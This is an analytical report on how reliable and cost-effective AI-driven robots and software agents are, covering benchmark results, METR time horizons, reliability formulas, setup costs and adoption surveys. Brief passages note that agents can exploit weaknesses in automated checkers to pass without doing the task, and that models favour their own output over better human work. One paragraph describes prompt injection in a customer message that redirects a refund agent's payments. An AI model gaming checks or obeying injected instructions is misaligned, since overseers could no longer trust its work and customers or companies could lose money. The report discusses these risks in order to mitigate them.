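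Astra's results varied greatly by task. It succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking, which every model completed every time. These tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

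Still, five practice runs are very little compared with the hours of recordings that Physical Intelligence collected for each chore. The test is an encouraging sign that a robot could learn a new job quickly, but a simulation can't show how well the same movements would work with real dishes.

Astra is less successful with real objects, but it is improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that XDOF, a robotics company, had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

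Whether language models are now better than dedicated robot models depends on the test. In the simulated test that 新智元 describes, four language models followed instructions and judged positions better than dedicated models did, but all four did worse than a dedicated model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many benchmarks, ranks two language models above every dedicated robot model. That ranking includes newer language models, which may explain the difference.

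#### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI has reorganised its staff around the idea that general-purpose models can control robots. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research group, and its hardware and applied robotics staff into its product division. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had expected robotics to build on video models such as Sora. The company says it changed course because its general models proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

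OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and it had already dropped Sora. It had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because it lacked robot data, and started another in 2024. It is still developing a humanoid, which it hopes to demonstrate publicly in 2027. The reorganisation shows what a well-informed company expects to work, but it is much weaker evidence than a test result.

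### Reliability

Most of these success rates are far too low for paid work. According to Playground, the share of benchmark tasks on which the best model succeeds in at least 80% of attempts rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. That is fast progress, but by the workload formula, a robot that makes 300 attempts an hour at 80% would still need two full-time attendants if each failure took two minutes to fix.

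In XDOF's results, the success rate more than doubled, but the failure rate fell by only 27%, from 80.4% to 58.8%. If failures kept falling by 27% every two months, the average success rate would reach 99% in a little over two years and 99.9% in nearly three and a half. Each further nine, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, would take about 15 months, compared with the roughly two years Karpathy remembered from Tesla. Two measurements are a very weak basis for a forecast, and the last few failures may be much harder to remove than the first.

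#### What 96% would mean on a working line

The best success rate, 96%, comes from a much narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the model controlled Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A separate reasoning model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

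Google calls the project a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, all of which matter. A 96% success rate could come from 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000, but with 25 trials the true rate could easily be as low as 80%.

It also matters whether Google counted brackets or whole containers. Suppose each container holds ten brackets and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure.

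| What succeeds 96% of the time | Brackets an hour | Failures an hour | Minutes of help an hour | Robots one attendant can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bracket | 300 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Each bracket | 120 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Each container of ten | 300 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 25 |
| Each container of ten | 120 | 0.5 | 1 | 62 |

If the 96% success rate is per bracket, only 66% of the ten-bracket containers would be entirely correct. At 120 brackets an hour, the robot would fill 12 containers and get about four of them wrong. Someone would have to find the mistakes before the brackets reached the cars, and checking every container could take longer than fixing the errors. A rate of 96% per bracket would also be well below the target of more than 99% that Figure had to meet at BMW. If the 96% is per container, the robot places about 99.6% of brackets correctly and needs very little help.

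The trial provides some evidence about transfer. 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the model improved substantially after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real Mercedes line. Cardenas is selling the robot, but a small drop is plausible when the parts are known in advance. The result suggests that a robot doing a narrow task can avoid a drop like the one in a16z's example, from 95% in the laboratory to 60% on site.

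Gemini Robotics 2.5 was less reliable on other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The previous model scored zero on the lid and the dustpan. The new model is much more versatile, but a factory still needs to choose the task carefully and train the robot for it.

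### Edge cases

General-purpose models should help most with edge cases, because broad knowledge of objects gives a robot a better chance with one it has never handled. Artificial Analysis partly tested this by changing the rooms and layouts, and XDOF by including soft objects such as T-shirts.

Even so, some changes that people would barely notice cause problems. In the test that 新智元 describes, all four language models did worse when the testers added noise to the images or partly blocked the lens. Dust and poor lighting could have the same effect in a warehouse.

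A robot can also get stuck after an error. When the testers removed GPT-6 Astra's record of its earlier actions, it put blocks into a box in two of four layouts, instead of all four. In the two failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. A robot with a good enough memory could notice it was stuck and ask for help before doing any damage. A model that recognises unusual items could also send them to a person in advance, as Amazon does with items unsuitable for its Vulcan arms.

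The rarest cases may become manageable only once many robots are working. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns, and runs it on 500 robots. If those robots worked at the pace of Vulcan's stowing arm for 20 hours a day, they would make 2.6 million attempts daily. A problem that occurred once in a million attempts would turn up two or three times a day, often enough for engineers to study it, while a startup with 14 robots might wait weeks to see it once.

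This gives Amazon a way around Brondmo's problem of needing a large fleet of robots to collect the data that would make people buy them. But 500 is only about one in 2,000 of Amazon's robots, and we can't tell from the number in use how often they succeed. Amazon's use of the model is evidence that a large operator finds the approach worth trying on a substantial scale, but it doesn't show that the model has solved picking.

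### Integration

Better models can reduce the time needed to set up a robot. According to The Robot Report, Google DeepMind says its July 2026 model has a version that runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Adapting the Apollo robots to the Mercedes line took a few weeks, which is still short for a factory project.

In the earlier example of a factory arm, the whole project cost $180,000. Suppose a general-purpose model halves the cost of fixtures and layout, because the robot can pick up parts lying at any angle, and also halves the cost of installation and training. That saves $35,000. If AI that writes software also halves the cost of connecting the robot to the factory's records, the total saving is $50,000, or 28% of the project cost.

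A factory handling 400,000 parts a year would then recover its money in 5.9 years instead of 8.2. That is a useful improvement, but many factories would still decide not to buy the robot. They would have to buy the arm and install guards with or without the model, and the model wouldn't increase the number of parts they handle.

A humanoid could save more on layout than an arm, because it could stand where a worker stands, without changes to the building. But the factory might need to assess what happens when the robot falls, which it doesn't have to do for an arm bolted to the floor.

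### Hardware and running costs

A better model doesn't make motors or batteries cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes, costs $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to bring it to the right place.

However, a better model can make cheaper hardware good enough. The designer of the Robot Olympics had expected using a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots had done both with cameras alone. GPT-6 Astra made its painting with a cheap arm. A robot that can see and correct its errors has less need for the expensive precision that Rethink's Baxter lacked. This also partly answers Brooks's argument about touch, although Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the Robot Olympics tasks, and a failed attempt with a key does no harm.

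Large models add a cost that older robots didn't have. Playground projects that, if progress since September continues, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark for about $12 each. That would buy 36 minutes of human work at $20 an hour, and is more than a factory would pay to have a bracket moved. Robots may therefore use the largest models only to plan or to recover from errors, and leave routine movements to a smaller one.

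Speed is another reason to divide the work. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, says that language models are slow to compute each command and that internet connections add further delay. It also says the models may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. The essay predicts that developers will overcome these limits, and models that run on the robot already avoid the internet delay.

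### Who is buying humanoids

Sales are rising quickly. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters combined, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Third-quarter shipments were therefore roughly 45% higher than the first-half average of about 11,000 a quarter.

Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Many of these customers want a robot that people will enjoy watching, which can be a good investment even if it replaces no labour and sometimes drops things. A factory buys a robot to do work, so it cares how often the robot succeeds and how much time someone must spend attending to it. A research laboratory may buy a humanoid to study what it can't yet do.

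Total shipments are therefore much weaker evidence of useful labour than they first appear. Some industrial orders are real but slow to start. AGCO, a farm equipment maker, has signed a commercial agreement to use Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids in its Kansas factory from 2027. Shipments would be evidence that humanoids are replacing labour only if most went to customers like AGCO and those customers ordered more after a year or two of use.

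The figures also don't show every maker growing. The market leader, the Chinese company AGIBOT, fell from a 43% share in the first half of the year to 28.8% in the third quarter. That works out to about 4,700 robots a quarter in the first half and 4,600 in the third quarter, so nearly all the growth went to its competitors.

### A failed forecast about investment

Despite doubts that humanoids were ready for work, investment in them rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. The annual State of AI report had predicted that investment would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Figure alone raised over $1 billion of the 2025 total, at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier.

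State of AI says its doubts about deployment were reasonable and may still prove right. It wrongly assumed that investors would wait for evidence of deployment. They were paying for the chance that foundation models would turn robots into a general platform, and even a small chance of that could justify a high price. SoftBank made a similar bet on Zume, and the size of its investment turned out to be no indication of whether pizza vans would make money.

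But investment can also bring deployment forward. If reliability depends on large fleets that collect data, somebody has to pay for thousands of robots before they cover their costs. $3 billion would build 60,000 robots at $50,000 each, which is what one of Tau's cleaners costs to make. Berkshire Grey ran out of time while its market was still developing. Today's humanoid companies have more money to keep them going while they wait, but they also have much higher valuations to justify.

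## Reliability and unusual cases in AI agents that work with software

A picking robot makes hundreds of short, similar attempts an hour, so its buyer can count the failures. An AI agent might spend hours on one programming job and then start a completely different one. Its success rate means little unless we know how hard the jobs were, so researchers measure how the rate falls as jobs get longer.

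### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

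METR pays specialists to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

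The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The specialists are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An experienced employee might do it much faster.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original study.

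The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. METR also has to estimate some of the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

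Forecasters of robots usually expected too much too soon, but at least one well-informed forecaster of AI agents underestimated their progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that AI agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when a new model's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

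### From half the time to 99%

Few employers would accept an agent that fails every other time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it reliably. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work that a task contains. If h is the 50% time horizon, then:

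success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes a one-day task 50% of the time would complete a two-day task 25% of the time. The formula would hold if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any step ruined the whole task, as in the 20-step robot jobs considered earlier.

Solving for t gives the length of the longest task an agent can complete at any required success rate. With h at 27 hours, the agent could complete 8.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, but only 23-minute tasks 99% of the time and 2.3-minute tasks 99.9% of the time.

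By the same formula, an agent would need a half-life 69 times as long as the task to complete a 27-hour task 99% of the time. Reaching that would take about six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another 12 months, half the time Karpathy remembered each one taking in Tesla's "march of nines".

#### Testing the formula

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which provide a partial test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and Ord gives those for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

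| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The formula is too optimistic for all three models, and by 76% for GPT-5. Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that every model was most likely to fail early in a task and became less likely to fail as it went on. Hamilton's version adds one number, k:

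success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord had assumed but worse at short ones. With a 27-hour horizon, the difference is large:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
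| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

On these assumptions, agents would take about three years, rather than 22 months, to go from completing a 27-hour task 50% of the time to completing it 99% of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about 20 months, close to Karpathy's estimate.

Neither column is reliable at 99% or above. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher, which would raise the table's 84 seconds to 28 minutes. Even METR's 80% figures are not measured independently, because METR reads them off the same fitted curve as the 50% figures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using a different statistical method, argues that the 80% figures are off by about a factor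 of ten.

For short tasks, the time a human needs is also a poor guide to how difficult the task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Under Ord's formula, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% as tasks shrink from 23 minutes to 2.3, almost exactly the range in which length made little difference. Splitting a half-hour job into smaller pieces may therefore improve reliability much less than the formula implies.

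METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 independent attempts without a failure, more than the number of tasks in the set Nguyen and Fithian studied.

### What happens when an agent tries again

Running the same task several times doesn't make up for this shortage, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

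Ord's formula puts GPT-5's success rate on tasks of this length between 40% and 63%. If each run succeeded independently at that rate, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on fewer than one task in ten, but this happened on two tasks in three. Nguyen and Fithian also had to account for correlation between runs of the same agent on the same task.

This pattern may also explain why agents seem less likely to fail as a task goes on. If an agent can do some tasks but not others, it fails early on the ones it can't do, so the attempts that get far are mostly at tasks it can do. Ord suggested in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have this effect, even if the failure rate within each task were constant.

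The consistency makes retrying less useful to an employer. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in five tries on 97% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, it would do so on only about 66%. But an employer who can identify the third of tasks that the agent does reliably can assign it those and leave the rest to people, as Amazon does with its Vulcan robots.

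It may be harder to recognise an unusual task than an unusual parcel. A warehouse worker can see that a bottle contains liquid, but the difficulty in a software task may lie in an ambiguous sentence or in something everyone at the company knows but nobody wrote down. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An employer could easily overlook such mistakes because the work might be competent in every other way.

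### Results on real work

METR tests AI agents on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, much as robot makers choose the objects their robots handle in demonstrations. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require gathering context and using several tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the available marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A model can average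 82% and still fail every task, because work that satisfies most requirements can still be unusable.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did best when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee.

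The scores may be rising quickly. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported averages of 65% for the previous leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in one version and OpenAI's gained none.

Epoch AI is a small organisation with unusual work, but METR found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' test designs did improve over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

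OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's method give 80% horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve on its employees' work. The ratio for Google's models is 41. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at the start of September.

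The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam had no METR measurements for these models, so converted their scores on another index. Critics have also objected that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But such large gaps are plausible, because METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes. Models have also improved at this kind of work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model that took nearly twice as long.

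#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It contained 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

The best agent at the time, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

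The freelance projects also test whether METR's horizons apply to other work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Given GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, Ord's formula predicts a 3% success rate on projects of that length, and a higher rate overall because half the projects were shorter. GPT-5 did worse than the formula predicted, probably because many projects required it to judge images and designs, while METR's tasks mostly involve code.

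### When a low success rate is good enough

A robot's failures are usually easy to notice, because the line stops or something lands on the floor. An agent that fails may hand over a report that looks finished, so someone has to check the successes as well. If checking takes c hours and a failed task takes a person m hours to redo, the human time per task is:

c + (1 − p)m

Without the agent, a person would have spent m hours on the task. The agent therefore saves labour whenever p is greater than c/m.

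Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking it takes one. The agent saves time if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. At 80%, it reduces the eight hours to an average of 2.6. A robot making 300 picks an hour at 80% would need two full-time attendants. The agent is useful at the same success rate because each success saves seven hours and each failure wastes only the hour spent checking. But if checking took six hours, as it might for a legal analysis that someone has to read against the original documents, the agent would need to succeed more than 75% of the time to save time.

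#### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the extreme case of work that is easy to check, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. A small program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. People then spend almost no time checking, so an AI agent with almost any success rate above zero is useful if computing is cheap enough.

An agent that proves a theorem in only 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of proving it at least once in 300 attempts. At $10 per attempt, that costs $3,000, and the failures do no harm because the proof checker rejects them. A laundry robot with a 1% success rate would need 300 attempts at every shirt for the same odds, and the failed attempts might ruin the shirt.

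Retrying works only if the agent has some chance of success, and GPT-5's results suggest that it has almost none on many tasks. A proof checker also can't verify that the theorem is the one the mathematician intended, so somebody still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

Most checkers are also less strict than Lean, and retrying makes their mistakes matter more. Suppose a set of software tests wrongly passes 1% of bad programs. If the agent writes a correct program half the time, about 1% of the programs that pass will be wrong. If it writes a correct one only 1% of the time, about half of those that pass will be wrong, because the agent submits 99 bad programs for every good one. An agent with a low success rate can therefore rely on retrying only if the checker's error rate is much lower than that success rate.

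Agents can also learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which an agent got a passing score without properly doing the task. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to rely on another AI model to check the work where quality is a matter of judgment, even though it would be cheap.

#### Payments and other actions that can't be undone

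An agent working on a copy of a program can break it and start again from the original. This gives it an advantage over a robot cook, which can't restore a burnt patty, but the advantage disappears once the agent's actions affect the outside world. The agent can't take back an email it has sent, and if it makes a mistake when paying an invoice, paying again may lose the money twice.

Suppose a clerk who makes no mistakes earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each invoice, which costs the company $1 in wages. Suppose also that each wrong payment permanently loses the company $1,000 on average. An agent that replaced the clerk entirely would have to pay more than 99.9% of invoices correctly to save more than it lost. For a three-minute task and a 27-hour horizon, Ord's original formula gives a success rate of 99.87%, and the version with k at 0.6 gives 98.4%. At those rates, the agent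 would lose an average of $1.28 or about $16 per invoice to save $1.

Both rates come from software tasks, and paying an invoice may be easier than a three-minute programming problem. But the rates show why an agent that can do days of programming might still be unfit to control a bank account.

A company can avoid much of the risk by letting the agent prepare payments without sending them. A simple program can then check each account number against a list of approved suppliers, and a person can approve the large payments. Mistakes can be corrected until the money is sent, though the company saves less labour than it hoped.

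### Updates, training data and shared mistakes

Developers can improve agents much faster than most robot companies can improve their machines. Miso took nine years to reach the third version of Flippy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Cotra notes, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Every customer can use a new model as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a technician to install a new arm. Robots that run on general-purpose models share part of this advantage, but a software update doesn't improve their motors or grippers.

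Software agents also have more training data than robots do. Developers first train them on vast amounts of text and code, then use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts millions of problems and is rewarded for answers that pass an automatic check. This produces new training data without anyone demonstrating the task. By contrast, extrapolating from Figure's results suggested that its package-sorting robot would need about 15,000 hours of human demonstrations to reach 99.4%.

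However, training data is plentiful only for tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. The tasks with the least training data therefore tend to be the ones where people also have to spend the most time checking the agent's work.

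Agents are more likely than robots to fail together, because copies of the same AI model have the same blind spots. Two robot arms may fail at different times because one has a worn gripper. If agents failed independently 1% of the time, a company could expect about ten failures in every 1,000 tasks and employ enough people to fix them. If the failures all came from one misunderstanding, such as how to read a new tax form, the agents might make no mistakes for months and then all fail on the same day.

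Shared blind spots also make one copy less useful for checking another. If two agents each miss 1% of errors independently, together they miss 0.01%. But if the second agent overlooks 80% of the errors the first one misses, together they miss 0.8%, which is hardly better than one agent alone. A different company's model may be a better checker, as long as it did not learn the same mistakes from the same data.

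## Fitting AI agents into organisations

A company has a lot to do before an AI agent can take over part of its work, even though an agent needs no fixtures, guards or floor space. Much of this preparation resembles what robot buyers had to pay for. But a good deal of it is office work, rather than physical work like moving a conveyor, so a more capable agent might do it itself.

### From a capable agent to routine use

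Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has to read order records, look up customers and send money, so somebody must connect it to several programs, much as a factory has to link a robot arm to its stock software. Agents can already write a lot of this connecting code. A link to a popular accounting program also works for every company that uses it, while many factories need their own fixtures. But however capable the agent is, the retailer still has to decide which accounts it may access.

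The agent also needs to know things that nobody has documented. In *AI, tools and transformation*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out that companies build standard software for common tasks, while staff handle the exceptions through spreadsheets, emails and calls. A refund clerk may know that one supplier always pays for broken glasses. These exceptions resemble the unusual items that troubled warehouse robots. A more capable agent could find many of them by reading years of emails and asking the clerk about the rest, though the clerk may not think to mention a rule that comes up once a year.

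Someone has to review an agent's output, just as an attendant looks after a robot. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but an organisation can safely cut back on checking only once it has evidence of that. A retailer whose agent handles 50,000 requests a year would see 300 in just over two days, enough to support a claim of 99% reliability if none contained a mistake. A law firm that uses an agent for 20 contracts a week would need 15 weeks to see as many. New versions can come out less than three months apart, so the firm could still be checking one when the next arrived. Fast progress is therefore a drawback where work accumulates slowly, because the firm must either start checking again or keep using the older model.

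Companies have to settle liability for an AI agent's mistakes, much as they have to get safety approval for a robot arm. If a retailer's agent promises a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, either the retailer or the agent's developer has to bear the loss. A more capable agent would make fewer costly mistakes and could draft the contract between the two companies, but it can't decide which of them accepts the risk.

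Security measures for an AI agent are like the guards around a robot arm, which limit the harm it can do. An attacker can hide instructions in a customer's message that tell a retailer's agent to send money to a different account. The retailer can reduce the risk by capping refunds and keeping the agent out of other accounts. More capable agents should recognise more of these tricks, but attackers can use better AI too.

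Finally, the retailer has to redesign people's jobs. If ten clerks each save 48 minutes a day, that adds up to one eight-hour job, but the retailer saves wages only if it rearranges the work, as with the fry cook who also packed orders. More capable agents help here too, because an agent that can do a whole job requires less rearranging than one that does a tenth of everyone's, but managers still have to make the change.

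The costs below are illustrative.

| Work | Similar cost for a robot | Setup cost now | Setup cost with a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting data and accounts | Links to stock and order software | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Finding unwritten rules | Preparing for unusual items | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Planning and testing the review of output | Installation and testing | $15,000 | $5,000 |
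| Settling liability | Safety approval | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Security | Guarding | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Redesigning jobs and training staff | Layout changes and staff training | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $100,000 | $55,000 |

If a clerk earning $20 an hour spends six minutes on a request, each request costs $2. Suppose the agent costs 20 cents a request to run and still needs a minute and a half of a person's time, worth 50 cents. It then saves $1.30 a request. At 50,000 requests a year, the retailer recovers the $100,000 spent on today's agent in a year and a half, or the $55,000 spent on the better one in ten months. At 10,000 requests a year, recovery takes 7.7 years with today's agent and 4.2 with the better one.

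Even those longer times hold only if the retailer can cut 750 paid hours a year, which is less than half a full-time job. A small company therefore has the same volume problem as a grocer with too few online orders, unless it can buy an agent that someone else has already set up for many similar companies.

### How many companies and workers use AI

Surveys of AI use give very different numbers because their respondents and questions differ. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they use AI in any business function. In the latest figures, published in December, 25.0% of establishments did, including over 60% of those in computing and publishing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The overall share was below 19% in March (Fortune, 2026). The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then aren't comparable.

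In Gallup's survey of a random sample of American employees, 16% used AI at work daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year (*Artificial Intelligence*). Daily use was 10% a year earlier (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*).

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

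| Survey | Respondents | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses | 25.0% use AI (reported December 2026) | Under 19% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | US employees | 16% use AI daily (August 2026) | 10% (August 2025) |
| McKinsey | People at organisations worldwide | 37% report some effect on operating profit (May–June 2026) | About the same (2025) |

The Census figure counts a corner shop and a large office as one establishment each, so it is a poor guide to the share of workers whose employers use AI. Growth in AI use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expect to be using AI within six months.

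These figures count a worker who asks a chatbot to polish an email as using AI, so they don't measure how many businesses use agents. McKinsey asked about agents separately and found that 40% of organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling them in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Largely fixed setup costs would explain this pattern, because a large company can spread them over more work.

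#### Time saved and profit

Workers say AI helps them. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of those who used AI said it had made them more productive, although 72% of those who answered that question were executives or senior managers. Gallup found in May that 65% of employees at organisations with AI saw a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) adds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration.

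For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer. Of the workers surveyed, 9% said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. More than half of workers used AI less than once a month. An employer can give a new project to someone who saves a full day a week, but 20 minutes saved by everyone is harder to use.

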